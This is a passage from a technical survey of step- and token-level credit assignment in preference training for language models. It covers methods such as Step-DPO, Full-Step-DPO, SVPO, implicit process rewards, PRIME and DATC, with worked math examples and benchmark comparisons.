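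Lu and colleagues apply the loss only to the text after the cut. This gives the same update as plain DPO on the two complete solutions, because their identical openings cancel. Any improvement must therefore come from the choice of training pairs. The researchers mix pairs that share an opening with ordinary pairs, which they say teach the general form of a solution.

They also gave plain DPO more ordinary pairs, so that both methods had about 30,000. Training with step-controlled pairs still gave higher accuracy on MATH for all three of their 7-billion-parameter models, by 0.3 to 2.2 points. The 2.2-point gain was for a model whose accuracy had fallen from 42.9% to 41.1% when the extra ordinary pairs were added. Compared with plain DPO on the smaller set, the gain for this model was 0.4 points.

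### Scoring every step

Xu and colleagues object that Step-DPO throws away everything after the first error, along with whatever the other steps could teach. Their method, Full-Step-DPO, keeps both complete solutions and gives each step its own weight. A process reward model scores step $i$ with a number $r_i$ between 0 and 1, and the weights are

$$\alpha_i = \frac{e^{\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(chosen solution)}, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{-\gamma r_i}}{\sum_j e^{-\gamma r_j}} \ \text{(rejected solution)}$$

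Each weight multiplies the gradient for its step, so training pushes harder to raise the probability of highly scored steps in the chosen solution and to lower the probability of poorly scored steps in the rejected one. The constant $\gamma$ controls how much the weights differ.

With the $\gamma$ of 0.5 used in the main experiments, the weights don't differ much. If the scorer gives the steps of the rejected shopping solution 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.26, 0.36 and 0.38, so the correct first step is penalized about 70% as much as the mistake in the second step. Even scores of 1 and 0 would give weights that differ by a factor of only 1.65.

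The step weights in each solution add up to 1, so as $\gamma$ approaches zero, the weight of each step approaches 1/3 in a three-step solution and 1/6 in a six-step solution. Xu and colleagues describe this limit as plain DPO, but plain DPO would give every step a weight of 1. Full-Step-DPO therefore also corrects for the number of steps, which may account for some of its effect.

Training the scorer takes little compute. A model writes 32 solutions to each problem, and each step gets the same label, correct or incorrect, as its solution's final answer. A correct step in a failed solution is therefore labeled incorrect, but the scorer can learn that such steps also appear in successful solutions. Labeling each step from several rollouts took much more compute and changed accuracy by only about one point. For each problem, Xu and colleagues then pair the four correct solutions that have the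 highest average scores with the four incorrect solutions that have the lowest.

Full-Step-DPO raised the four starting models' MATH accuracy by 1.5 to 2.4 points. It also improved seven of the eight results on the two harder sets.

### Step values from tree search

*Step-level Value Preference Optimization for Mathematical Reasoning*, by Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), introduces SVPO, which finds preference pairs by using Monte Carlo tree search to explore many partial solutions at once. The problem is the root of the tree, each branch is a possible next step, and a path from the root is a partial solution.

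The search repeatedly follows promising or rarely visited branches, adds new steps at the end and scores the result. A finished solution scores 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong, and an unfinished one scores 0 for now. The value of a step is the average score of all the searches that passed through it. In the shopping problem, suppose four searches go through "12 + 5 = 17" and three end correctly, which gives that step a value of 0.5. If four go through "12 + 5 = 18" and only one ends correctly, that step has a value of −0.5. The two steps then form a preference pair, with the first preferred, without anyone reading them.

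The search also supplies training data for a value model, which is a small addition to the policy and predicts these values. The loss combines ordinary DPO on the step pairs with two other terms. One trains the value model to rank the chosen step higher by some margin, and the other keeps the policy's implicit reward difference close to the value model's difference.

Chen and colleagues searched for solutions to 15,000 problems, using a model that could run Python code. SVPO reached 59.5% on MATH, compared with 57.1% for DPO on whole solutions. Without the term that ties the policy to the value model, it reached 58.3%, so step pairs account for at most about half of the gain. Using the value model to guide search at test time raised accuracy to 67.2%, but this takes more computation per question and is weak evidence of how well the pairs trained the policy.

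According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), tree search has become a common way to judge steps. Some versions use the model's own evaluation of its work instead of a known answer. *CPL* (2024) favors tree search because finding the first error, though it may give more accurate preferences, explores little of the space of possible solutions. A tree also contains pairs in which neither step is wrong but one leads to success more often.

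The value estimates behind such pairs can be noisy, and the gap in value between two steps varies widely. Steps with success rates of 90% and 10% would get the same preference label as steps with rates of 55% and 45%. Step-APO, the method in *CPL*, therefore adds the estimated advantages of both steps to the DPO loss, so that training depends on the size of the gap as well as on which step is preferred.

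### Gains over plain DPO

The table compares each method with plain DPO on the same starting model. All figures are percentages of problems solved.

| Method | Starting model | MATH, plain DPO | MATH, step method | GSM8K, plain DPO | GSM8K, step method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | Qwen2-7B-SFT | 55.0 | 55.8 | – | – |
| Step-DPO | Qwen2-72B-SFT | 62.5 | 64.1 | – | – |
| Step-Controlled DPO | Mistral-7B trained on solutions with code | 45.7 | 47.7 | 79.0 | 80.1 |
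| Step-Controlled DPO | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 29.0 | 29.3 | 81.4 | 81.7 |
| Step-Controlled DPO | MathCoder-Mistral-7B | 41.1 | 43.3 | 78.3 | 80.4 |
| Step-Controlled DPO | InternLM2-20B | 57.5 | 58.1 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Full-Step-DPO | DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT | 51.7 | 53.2 | 87.3 | 87.9 |
| Full-Step-DPO | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 24.8 | 30.5 | 70.7 | 81.4 |
| Full-Step-DPO | Llama-3-8B-SFT | 23.4 | 35.0 | 62.3 | 82.0 |
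| Full-Step-DPO | Qwen2-7B-SFT | 20.0 | 55.4 | 27.3 | 89.3 |
| SVPO | DeepSeekMath-Base-7B | 57.1 | 59.5 | 78.9 | 81.7 |

Full-Step-DPO's large gains come from comparison with a failed baseline. In tests by Xu and colleagues, plain DPO cut the Qwen model's MATH score from 53.9% to 20.0%, but Lai and colleagues got 55.0% with plain DPO on the same model. Lu and colleagues used plain DPO to bring MetaMath-Mistral-7B to 81.4% on GSM8K, the same score that Full-Step-DPO reached. These comparisons are rough because the papers used different data and settings, but they suggest that much of Full-Step-DPO's advantage would disappear against a well-tuned baseline.

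Where plain DPO worked, the step methods added between 0.3 and 2.4 points on MATH, all with models from 2024 or earlier. These gains are modest for methods meant to fix a basic flaw. One reason may be that training on thousands of pairs with outcome labels already gives some rough credit to individual steps.

### The eightfold gain in data efficiency

*RL on Incorrect Synthetic Data Scales the Efficiency of LLM Math Reasoning by Eight-Fold* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) compares how many problems each training method needs to reach the same accuracy. GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote new mathematics problems with solutions, and two 7-billion-parameter models were trained on datasets of different sizes.

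The baseline was supervised fine-tuning on the stronger models' solutions. Training the small model to imitate its own correct solutions was as good as having twice as many problems. Also training it on its incorrect solutions, with a step-level form of DPO, was as good as having eight times as many.

The factor of eight is therefore relative to imitation. No such factor exists for plain DPO, which did not improve on the imitation baseline even after Setlur and colleagues adjusted $\beta$. They mention that randomly paired solutions need extra loss terms to work well. One such term greatly improved Pang and colleagues' results, so adding it to plain DPO might have narrowed the difference.

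The factor also counts synthetic problems and involves no human comparisons. Imitation uses these problems inefficiently. Its error rate fell roughly as $D^{-0.05}$ on MATH and $D^{-0.15}$ on GSM8K, where $D$ is the number of problems. On these curves, eight times as much data reduces the error rate by about 10% on MATH and 27% on GSM8K, so an error rate of 60% on MATH would fall to about 54%.

The method assigns credit by sampling eight wrong solutions per problem and estimating a value for every step. The value is the chance that at least one of five completions from that step succeeds. If a single completion succeeds 20% of the time after the incorrect step "12 + 5 = 18", the value is $1 - 0.8^5$, or 0.67. If it succeeds 1% of the time, the value is 0.05. Using five attempts emphasizes mistakes from which the model almost never recovers. It also makes the estimates less noisy when most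 values are close to 1.

The program cuts each wrong solution after the first step with the lowest value and uses the shortened text as the rejected response. The chosen response is a complete correct solution. For the shopping problem, the rejected response might be "Four pens cost 12; 12 + 5 = 18" and the chosen response "4 × 3 = 12; 12 + 5 = 17; 20 − 17 = 3". Training still penalizes the correct step "Four pens cost 12" because it is part of the rejected response. The method differs from plain DPO only in removing the steps after the mistake.

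This approach needs fewer problems but more computation. If a wrong solution has five steps, generating even one set of five completions per step takes 200 completions for each problem.

### Why incorrect solutions helped

Imitation can teach irrelevant steps along with useful ones. In one problem, Betty is saving for a 100-dollar wallet and already has half the money. The small model's solution states that she needs 100 × 2 = 200 dollars in total, then ignores this number and reaches the right answer by other steps. A model that imitates this solution also learns to write the useless multiplication, and on a new problem it might use the result.

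Setlur and colleagues tested this explanation by altering solutions to include steps that usually lead to failure, while keeping the final answers correct. A model trained to imitate the altered solutions did worse than the model that had produced them. Step-level DPO then improved its accuracy by more than 6 points. The estimates had identified the harmful steps because completions from those steps often failed.

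Another test also used low-value steps from correct solutions as rejected texts. This lowered the error rate on MATH for every dataset size. The method directly addresses lucky solutions, because a low-value step can count against a solution even when the final answer is right.

The method depends on the starting model still failing often enough. Setlur and colleagues showed this with a small puzzle in which several paths lead out from the center of a star and the model must write the path to a given end point. Only the first move is hard, because after that the model can copy the rest of the path from the description. Step-level training worked well on a model whose imitation training had stopped early, but it was no better than further imitation when that training had gone on too long. By then the model had memorized the first moves in its training puzzles, so rollouts from those moves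 succeeded and their estimated values did not reveal the problem.

### The link to advantage-weighted reinforcement learning

Setlur and colleagues also proved that DPO on suitable step pairs has the same best policy as a form of reinforcement learning. *GPO* (2025) gives a closely related theorem. In its version, the reference model writes the partial solution and both candidate steps, and the labels depend on each step's advantage $A$, the change it makes to the expected chance of success. The best policy then also maximizes

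$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}} \left[ \sum_i \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \, \exp\!\left( \frac{A(x, y_{<i}; y_i)}{\beta} \right) \right]$$

where $y_i$ is step $i$ and $y_{<i}$ everything before it. Without the exponential, this would be imitation of the reference model's own solutions. The exponential makes helpful steps count more and harmful ones less.

The reason is short. If the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model with the advantages as rewards, DPO fits log-ratios whose differences, multiplied by $\beta$, equal the differences in advantage. After any given opening, the resulting policy is

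$$\pi^*(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}) \, \exp\!\left( \frac{A(x, y_{<i}; y_i)}{\beta} \right)$$

Maximizing the weighted sum gives the same formula, since a weighted sum of log-probabilities is greatest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights.

Suppose that after "Four pens cost 12" the reference model writes 17 60% of the time and 18 40% of the time. It then succeeds 95% of the time after 17 and 10% after 18, or 61% overall, so the advantage of 17 is 0.34 and that of 18 is −0.51. With a $\beta$ of 0.5, the best policy writes 17 89% of the time, and with a $\beta$ of 0.1 it almost always does. If all wordings of the first step lead to success equally often, their advantages are zero and their probabilities don't change.

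The theorem requires noisy labels. The advantages of 17 and 18 differ by 0.85, so under the Bradley-Terry model the wrong sum would be labeled better in 30% of comparisons. In real step pairs, the step with the higher value is always labeled better. DPO can then keep lowering the loss by widening the gap between the two steps without limit, and how far the policy moves depends on when training stops. The theorem therefore describes what can be learned from the pairs, but not the policy that training will produce in practice.

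The two objectives can also behave differently during training, even though they have the same optimum. Every weight in the advantage-weighted sum is positive, so harmful steps become less likely only because better ones gain probability. DPO directly lowers the probability of harmful steps, which can cause displacement.

GPO itself uses advantages to find the critical step of a solution, restarts from there and trains on the new attempts. The theorem covers a simplified variant that compares pairs at every step. In one comparison, GPO combined with DPO beat plain DPO on all seven scores. Five scores rose by about 1 to 4.4 points. The other two each rose from 20.0% to 26.7%, which would be two more correct answers on a test of 30 questions.

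### Learning from steps without pairs

A step pair needs two continuations of the same text. These are easy to generate when a model can restart a mathematics solution at any point, but many existing datasets contain only separate solutions labeled as successes or failures. Two methods from late 2024, OREO and Direct Advantage-Based Policy Optimization, can learn from such data.

DPO needs pairs because the unknown term $\beta \log Z$ cancels only when two responses follow the same text. OREO learns this term instead. For a partial solution $s$, it is the value

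$$V(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[ e^{r/\beta} \mid s \right]$$

where $r$ is the final reward and the average runs over the reference model's completions. For the best policy, the log-ratio of each step multiplied by $\beta$ equals the change in $V$ that the step causes. A single solution therefore provides one equation per step, and OREO trains the policy and a value model together so that the equations hold.

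If $\beta$ is 0.5 and a right answer has a reward of 1, $V$ in the example is 0.79 before the addition, 0.98 after 17 and 0.25 after 18. The equations then raise the probability of 17 from 60% to 87%. This is slightly less than the 89% above because $V$ measures success on an exponential scale.

Direct Advantage-Based Policy Optimization first trains a critic to predict the chance of success after each step. It then trains the policy separately, moving the policy's log-ratio for a step toward a target proportional to that step's advantage. The target reflects how much a step helps or hurts, which an ordinary preference label does not record.

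Neither method needs matching alternatives, but both rely heavily on learned values. If the critic overrates a step, the policy will learn to write it more often. A method that trains on pairs of steps has the same weakness when it ranks them by estimated value, though an error that raises both values equally doesn't change the ranking.

### Critical steps for agents

Agents also act in many steps, such as searching the web, opening a page and entering data into a form. Most of these actions are routine, and a failed attempt may contain just one decision that mattered. *Critical Step Optimization* (2026) trains only on steps where a different action turns a failure into a success. In each preference pair, the original action is rejected and the successful alternative is chosen. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* describes a similar approach called CausalFlow, which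 changes one step of a failed attempt and keeps the correction if validation succeeds.

Suppose an agent must book the cheapest morning train, but it sorts the results by departure time and picks the first one. Replaying the attempt with the results sorted by price leads to the right booking, so the two sorting actions form a preference pair. Opening the website and entering the date yield no pairs, because no other action at those steps would have changed the outcome. This check is stricter than asking a model which action looks better, because the alternative has to lead to the right outcome when the agent continues from it.

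A single success is weak evidence, however. Suppose the agent would complete a task 20% of the time if it tried again from any of ten steps, and none of the alternative actions is better than the original. With one attempt per step, the chance that at least one alternative appears to lead to success is $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%. Repeated runs of both the original action and the alternative would reveal most of these false discoveries, but require more computation. The environment must also allow the agent to return to an earlier state, which is easy on a simulated website but often impossible after a real email or payment. The test can also miss errors. If an attempt contains two mistakes that would each ruin it, correcting one won't produce a success unless the agent happens to avoid the other.

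## Token rewards implied by a preference-trained model

Training on single steps requires an annotator, another model or many rollouts to judge each step. But a model trained with DPO on whole responses already provides a number for every token, which is the token's contribution to the response's log-ratio. If these numbers track quality, preference training yields token and step scores without step labels.

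### From the response to its tokens

A response's log-ratio is a sum with one term per token:

$$h_\theta(x, y) = \sum_t h_t, \qquad h_t = \log \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $t$ after the text before it, and $q_t$ is the probability that the reference model gives to the same token.

The original derivation of DPO treats a response as a single choice and gives a meaning only to the sum. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, derive the same loss by treating each token as a separate action. The situation $s_t$ is the text so far, and the action adds one token to it. Suppose that each token earns a hidden reward $r_t$ and that the Bradley-Terry model applies to the totals. Let $V(s_t)$ be the best penalized reward that any policy can expect from $s_t$ onward. The best policy then satisfies

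$$\beta\, h^*_t = r_t + V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t)$$

A token's log-ratio multiplied by $\beta$ therefore equals its immediate reward plus the change it makes to the value expected from the rest of the response. This sum is a version of the advantage that accounts for the penalty.

When these equations are added up over a response, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value at the end is zero, which leaves

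$$\beta\, h^*(x, y) = \sum_t r_t - V(x)$$

$V(x)$ cancels between the two responses, just as $Z(x)$ did, and the result is the ordinary DPO loss. Training doesn't change at all. The derivation only adds a way to read the trained model, in which each token's log-ratio estimates how much that token helps or hurts. ($Q^*$ in the title is the usual symbol for the value of taking an action and acting optimally afterwards.)

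In the previous section's OREO example, $V$ was 0.79 before the addition, 0.98 after 17 and 0.25 after 18. Only the final answer earns a reward in that example, but the implied reward is about 0.2 for writing 17 and about −0.5 for writing 18.

These are the rewards implied by the best policy, and a trained model may be far from that policy. Rafailov and colleagues prove that every language model is the best policy for some set of token rewards. One can therefore always read a model's log-ratios as values, but those values may be wrong.

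The implied rewards are also negative on average for text that the reference model writes. In the example, weighting 17 and 18 by how often the reference model writes them gives an average of about −0.1. In general, the average is $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$, which can't be positive. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the chosen responses before running DPO. Rafailov and colleagues conclude that chosen responses should then become less likely on average. This is another reason for likelihood displacement, but it doesn't show whether the lost probability goes to better or worse responses.

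### Whether errors get low rewards

Rafailov and colleagues examined token rewards in a 2.8-billion-parameter model they had trained with DPO to summarize Reddit posts. In one post, the writer asked for a salary of $38,000 to $45,000 and was offered $38,000 for an entry-level job. The researchers changed a correct summary to say that the offer was $250,000 and the job was a management position. The model gave low rewards to the altered words, and the rewards for the other words barely changed. It also identified the second error when the first was already in the text. The training labels compared only whole summaries, so the model must have learned some credit assignment from them.

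This evidence is a few examples inspected by eye, and the researchers call for larger tests. A salary of 250,000 dollars for someone who asked for 45,000 is also an easy error to spot.

A less direct test used beam search to find more likely responses. If the theory is right, this amounts to searching for responses with higher rewards. When the search kept five partial texts at a time, the model's win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose by 10% to 15%. With more than five, the summaries became much longer and the win rate fell. The implied rewards seem to be useful for responses close to ordinary ones but misleading for those further away.

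Token rewards failed more clearly on a programming task. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Impact of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to translate questions into database queries. They built the preference pairs by running queries to see which were right. As DPO training went on, accuracy peaked and then fell, but the model's implicit reward for its own queries kept rising. The share of queries that would not run grew from 2.0% to 19.6%. In one such query, the model gave an exceptionally high reward to a wrong token that never appeared in the training data.

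The problem largely disappeared when the responses included written reasoning before the query. The implicit reward then leveled off along with accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones more reliably. Liu and colleagues didn't measure whether it also identified the faulty step in the reasoning.

### What the comparisons leave open

A preference label depends only on the totals for the two responses. Suppose again that the rejected shopping solution has a log-ratio of −2.5 and the chosen one 1.5. The table shows two ways to divide the −2.5 among the steps.

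| Step of the rejected solution | First split | Second split |
|---|---|---|
| Four pens cost 12 (right) | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| 12 + 5 = 18 (wrong) | −2.4 | −0.5 |
| 20 − 18 = 2 (follows from step 2) | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Total | −2.5 | −2.5 |

The first split assigns the penalty to the mistake, and the second assigns most of it to a correct step. With a $\beta$ of 0.1, the loss on this pair is 0.51 in both cases, so the label provides no basis for choosing between them.

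Other preference pairs can help rule out a split. Suppose they require a log-ratio of 1.5 for a correct solution that also opens with "Four pens cost 12". Under the second split, the rest of that solution would need a log-ratio of 3, so the trained model would have to be about 20 times as likely as the reference model to continue this way. That is impossible if the reference model does so more than 5% of the time, because the trained model's probability would exceed 1. Shared openings thus help narrow down token rewards, much as shared situations help in the theory of outcome supervision.

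Comparisons cannot fully determine the token rewards, however many the developer collects. The developer could choose any function $\Phi$ of the text so far that is zero at the end of a response, and add $\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$ to the reward of every token. Over a whole response, these additions sum to $-\Phi(x)$, which is the same for both responses in a pair because they share the prompt $x$. The additions therefore change neither the probabilities of the comparisons nor the best policy. For example, no set of comparisons can distinguish a reward function that gives 1 at the end for a right answer from one that gives each token the resulting change in the chance of success.

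DPO always gives the version in which the reward is spread across the tokens. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this changes neither the preferences nor the best policy. It does matter for judging which steps are true because, as with rollout labels, a wrong step gets only a small penalty if the model usually recovers from it.

### Step scores from outcome labels

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, turn this idea into a process reward model. They train a language model on outcome labels, using $r_\theta(y) = \beta\, h_\theta(x, y)$ as the score of a whole solution. The score of a step is then $\beta$ times the sum of the log-ratios of its tokens. The running total has an exact interpretation:

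$$\beta \sum_{i \le t} h_i = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[ e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta} \;\middle|\; x, y_{\le t} \right]$$

The average is over all the ways the reference model might continue the text. The equation holds because $e^{r_\theta(y)/\beta}$ is the trained model's probability for the whole solution divided by the reference model's, and this ratio equals the ratio for the text so far times the ratio for the rest. The second ratio averages to 1, since weighting each continuation by $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ cancels the denominator and leaves the sum of the trained model's probabilities.

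The running total is therefore the model's forecast of the finished solution's score. Since the equation holds for any pair of language models, it makes the step scores consistent with the solution scores but doesn't guarantee that either is accurate. If the model gives high scores to solutions that reach the right answer by luck, those high scores are spread across their steps.

The forecast gives extra weight to the best continuations. Suppose that 10% of continuations would score 1 and the rest 0. The average is 0.1 and the maximum is 1. The formula gives 0.25 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and 0.88 when it is 0.05, the value that Yuan and colleagues used. At 0.05, the forecast depends mostly on whether a good continuation exists. Yuan and colleagues see the forecast as a compromise between labeling a step as good if any rollout from it succeeds, which is too generous, and scoring it by the share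 of rollouts that succeed, which is too harsh when the model is weak.

The method doesn't require pairs of solutions. Besides DPO, Yuan and colleagues tried the cross-entropy loss, which treats $\sigma(r_\theta(y))$ as the predicted probability that a single solution is correct. This loss can be applied to problems whose sampled solutions are all wrong, whereas DPO can't.

### Results against other process reward models

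Yuan and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 33,000 mathematics problems with eight solutions each. They used the trained model to choose among solutions to 500 MATH problems, ranking each solution by its lowest step score. For comparison, they trained a process reward model on the same data with the Math-Shepherd method, which uses rollouts to label steps. They also tested openly available reward models, including two from the RLHFlow project. The table gives the percentage of problems solved when choosing among 64 solutions from each of three models. The last column averages the results across the three models and across choices among 4, 16 and 64 solutions.

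| Scorer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Average, all settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one attempt) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before training | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 | 45.8 |
| Math-Shepherd method | 26.8 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 47.8 |
| Better RLHFlow model at 64 solutions from Llama | 25.2 | 55.8 | 73.0 | 49.1 |
| Implicit scores, DPO | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 | 50.4 |
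| Implicit scores, cross-entropy | 28.0 | 53.0 | 67.2 | 48.4 |
| Implicit scores, KTO | 18.6 | 50.8 | 67.2 | 45.7 |

The scorer trained with DPO did best overall. The one trained with KTO, another loss for single labeled responses, did no better than ranking solutions by their probability under the untrained Llama model, so Yuan and colleagues overstate their results when they claim that all their variants beat the baselines. The DPO scorer scored 4.6 points above this simple baseline, and the Math-Shepherd method scored 2.0 points above it. With 500 test problems, the DPO scorer's 1.3-point lead over the RLHFlow model could be chance.

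The saving in computation is clearer, because outcome training needs no extra completions to label the steps. Collecting the data and training the scorer took 38.8 times as much computation with the Math-Shepherd method as with cross-entropy. (The abstract describes this as a difference in the amount of training data, but the measurement is of computation.)

After training, scoring takes longer because both the trained model and the reference model must process each solution. The total time for generating and scoring solutions was about 50% higher than with ordinary process reward models when Mistral 7B generated them, but only 10% higher when the 70-billion-parameter Llama did. Leaving out the reference model during scoring reduced accuracy only slightly.

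Cross-entropy training also worked with few labels. The scorer improved the results of all three models even with one labeled solution per problem. Adding solutions seemed to help more than adding problems, whereas Hou and colleagues found that more problems with fewer solutions each worked better. They kept the dataset size fixed, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable.

The most surprising result was that adding step labels did not improve accuracy. When Yuan and colleagues trained the DPO-trained scorer further on labels from the Math-Shepherd method, its average accuracy over all nine settings went from 50.4% to 50.1%. But these labels come from rollouts and also depend only on final answers, so the test compares two ways of extracting information from outcomes and doesn't show that human step labels would be useless. Yuan and colleagues warn against that conclusion, since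 the labels were noisy and a different training method might have made better use of them.

The DPO-trained model was a good scorer, but training made it worse at solving problems itself. It solved 25.8% of the problems, down from 45.2% before training. The KTO-trained model, which was the worst scorer, improved to 46.6%. A developer who wants better solutions therefore has to use the scores to train a separate policy.

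### Token rewards in reinforcement learning

Ordinary RLHF gives the policy its reward at the end of the response. Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), which Zhong, Shan and colleagues proposed in *DPO Meets PPO* (2024), adds a reward at every token. It first trains a model with DPO on the preference pairs and freezes it. PPO then trains the policy with the token reward

$$r_t = \beta_1\, h^{\text{DPO}}_t - \beta_2\, h_t$$

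where $h^{\text{DPO}}_t$ is the token's log-ratio under the frozen DPO model and $h_t$ is its log-ratio under the policy in training. The last token also receives the score of an ordinary reward model. The second term is the usual penalty for leaving the reference model.

It isn't obvious that this should improve on DPO. If $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ were equal and there were no final score, the expected total would be $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{DPO}})$, and the best policy would be the DPO model itself. Any improvement has to come from the final score, a larger $\beta_1$, or imperfect training. If $\beta_1$ is twice $\beta_2$, for example, a response that DPO made 3 times as likely becomes 9 times as likely before rescaling. The larger $\beta_1$ amplifies the changes DPO made, including the wrong ones.

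RTO's advantage over PPO is easier to explain, because the policy gets feedback early in a response. Zhong and colleagues report that RTO's win rate was 7.5 points higher than PPO's on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points higher on Arena-Hard, and that RTO matched PPO with about an eighth of the data. In *S2T-RLHF*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) object that RTO inherits the limitations of DPO's model of preferences and adds another training stage.

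A frozen scorer also becomes less reliable as the policy changes, as does any fixed process reward model. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan et al., 2025) introduced PRIME, which updates the scorer during training. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers. These outcome labels train the scorer with the cross-entropy loss, and the updated scorer then gives every token a reward of $\beta$ times its log-ratio. PRIME can update the scorer on every batch because it needs only outcome labels, whereas collecting new step labels each time would be far too expensive.

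The update combines two parts. The first compares a solution's outcome with the average outcome of the other solutions to the same problem, and it is the same for every token. The second subtracts a similar baseline from the token rewards, then adds them up from the current token to the end. In the rejected shopping solution, suppose the three steps have token rewards of 0, −0.5 and 0. Without the baseline, the sums from each step onward are −0.5, −0.5 and 0. The second part therefore penalizes the correct first step as much as the mistake, but it doesn't penalize the harmless subtraction that follows the mistake. Only other solutions that begin the same way and succeed can offset the first step's penalty.

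Starting from a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, PRIME raised the average over several reasoning benchmarks by 15.1 points. Most of this gain could come from reinforcement learning in general, so the comparison with outcome rewards alone is more informative. PRIME reached the same training reward as that baseline in 40% as many steps, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. Each step takes longer because of the scorer, so the saving in time is smaller than the saving in samples.

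These methods take the log-ratios from a separate model trained on labels. In a small single-run test, *ARCA* (Lafuente-Mercado, 2026) instead weighted tokens by the size of the current policy's own log-ratios. This gave lower accuracy than weighting them equally.

### Dividing a reward among sentences

Another approach keeps the ordinary reward model and divides each response's score among its parts. Chen and colleagues argue that dividing the score directly among tokens can make training less stable, because people judge sentences or claims, and a noisy score for a whole response contains little information about any single word. Their method, S2T-RLHF, divides the score among sentences first and then among the tokens of each sentence.

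To estimate a sentence's influence, the method replaces it with several variants and records how the reward model's score changes. A regression relates these changes to changes in the sentence's embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. This gives an influence vector $v_i$ for each sentence, which is longer when the score is more sensitive to what the sentence means. A rule borrowed from bargaining theory then finds positive coefficients $b_i$ such that

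$$b_i u_i = 1, \qquad u_i = \sum_j (v_i \cdot v_j)\, b_j$$

and gives sentence $i$ a share of the score proportional to $u_i$. If two sentences have unrelated influence vectors of lengths 2 and 1, the coefficients are 0.5 and 1, and $u$ is 2 and 1. A score of 3 becomes 2 for the first sentence and 1 for the second. Within each sentence, a small network trained along with the policy sets token shares that add up to one. PPO uses the result to adjust the weight of each token in its update.

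Chen and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model on a public dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4o-mini preferred its responses to those of ordinary RLHF in about 53% of comparisons, preferred the RLHF responses in 36.5%, and rated the rest as ties. Against SCAR, which divides the reward among tokens using a different game-theory idea, the split was about 48% to 43%. The training signals fluctuated less over three runs. Dividing the reward only among tokens was more likely to cause problems early in training at high learning rates.

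Tests of the method's separate parts give only mixed support to the argument for sentences. With GPT-4o-mini as judge, the full method beat the sentence-only version by 54.5% to 35.4%, a slightly wider margin than it had over ordinary RLHF, but it beat the token-only version by only about 49% to 42%. With a reward model as judge, the sentence-only version came closer to the full method. The full method's policy also ended furthest from the reference model, which may explain part of its higher reward.

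### Weighting tokens by the reward model's gradient

Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment, or DATC, works with GRPO, which normally gives all the tokens of a response the same advantage $A$. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, ask how much the update at each token would change the reward model's score. The reward model's gradient gives an estimate of how the score would change if the policy shifted probability from one candidate token to another at that position. The number $d_t$ measures how far raising the probability of the token actually written would move the policy in the direction that raises the score. The token's new advantage is

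$$\tilde{A}_t = A\, w_t, \qquad w_t = T\, \frac{e^{A d_t / \tau}}{\sum_s e^{A d_s / \tau}}$$

where $T$ is the number of tokens and $\tau$ controls how unequal the weights are. The weights average 1, and the main experiments kept each one below 4.

In a rejected response, $A$ is negative, so tokens with a negative $d_t$ get the most weight. If $A d_t / \tau$ is 1 for the mistaken 18 and 0 for two other tokens, the weights are 1.73, 0.64 and 0.64, so training penalizes the 18 most.

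The table gives win rates in percent after training on general instructions. The base models had a little supervised fine-tuning first.

| Starting model | AlpacaEval, GRPO | AlpacaEval, DATC | Arena-Hard, GRPO | Arena-Hard, DATC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B-Base | 37.4 | 49.6 | 28.5 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-14B-Instruct | 72.8 | 73.7 | 73.6 | 74.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Base | 9.7 | 12.6 | 2.8 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 21.6 | 27.1 | 8.4 | 9.4 |

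DATC's figures are averages over three runs. The gains for Qwen3-14B-Instruct are smaller than the variation between those runs, so only the other three models provide evidence of an improvement. The AlpacaEval win rates aren't adjusted for length, but at least for the Llama base model, DATC's responses were shorter than GRPO's by the end of training. DATC used 5.7% to 9.1% more processor time.

Hu and colleagues also shuffled the weights among the tokens of each response. On Qwen3-14B-Base, this lowered the AlpacaEval win rate to 32.6%, below ordinary GRPO, so the gain depends on which tokens get more weight. RED, an earlier method that rewards each token for the change in the reward model's score as the text grows, reached only 13.2%, possibly because reward models are trained on complete responses and may score unfinished text inaccurately.

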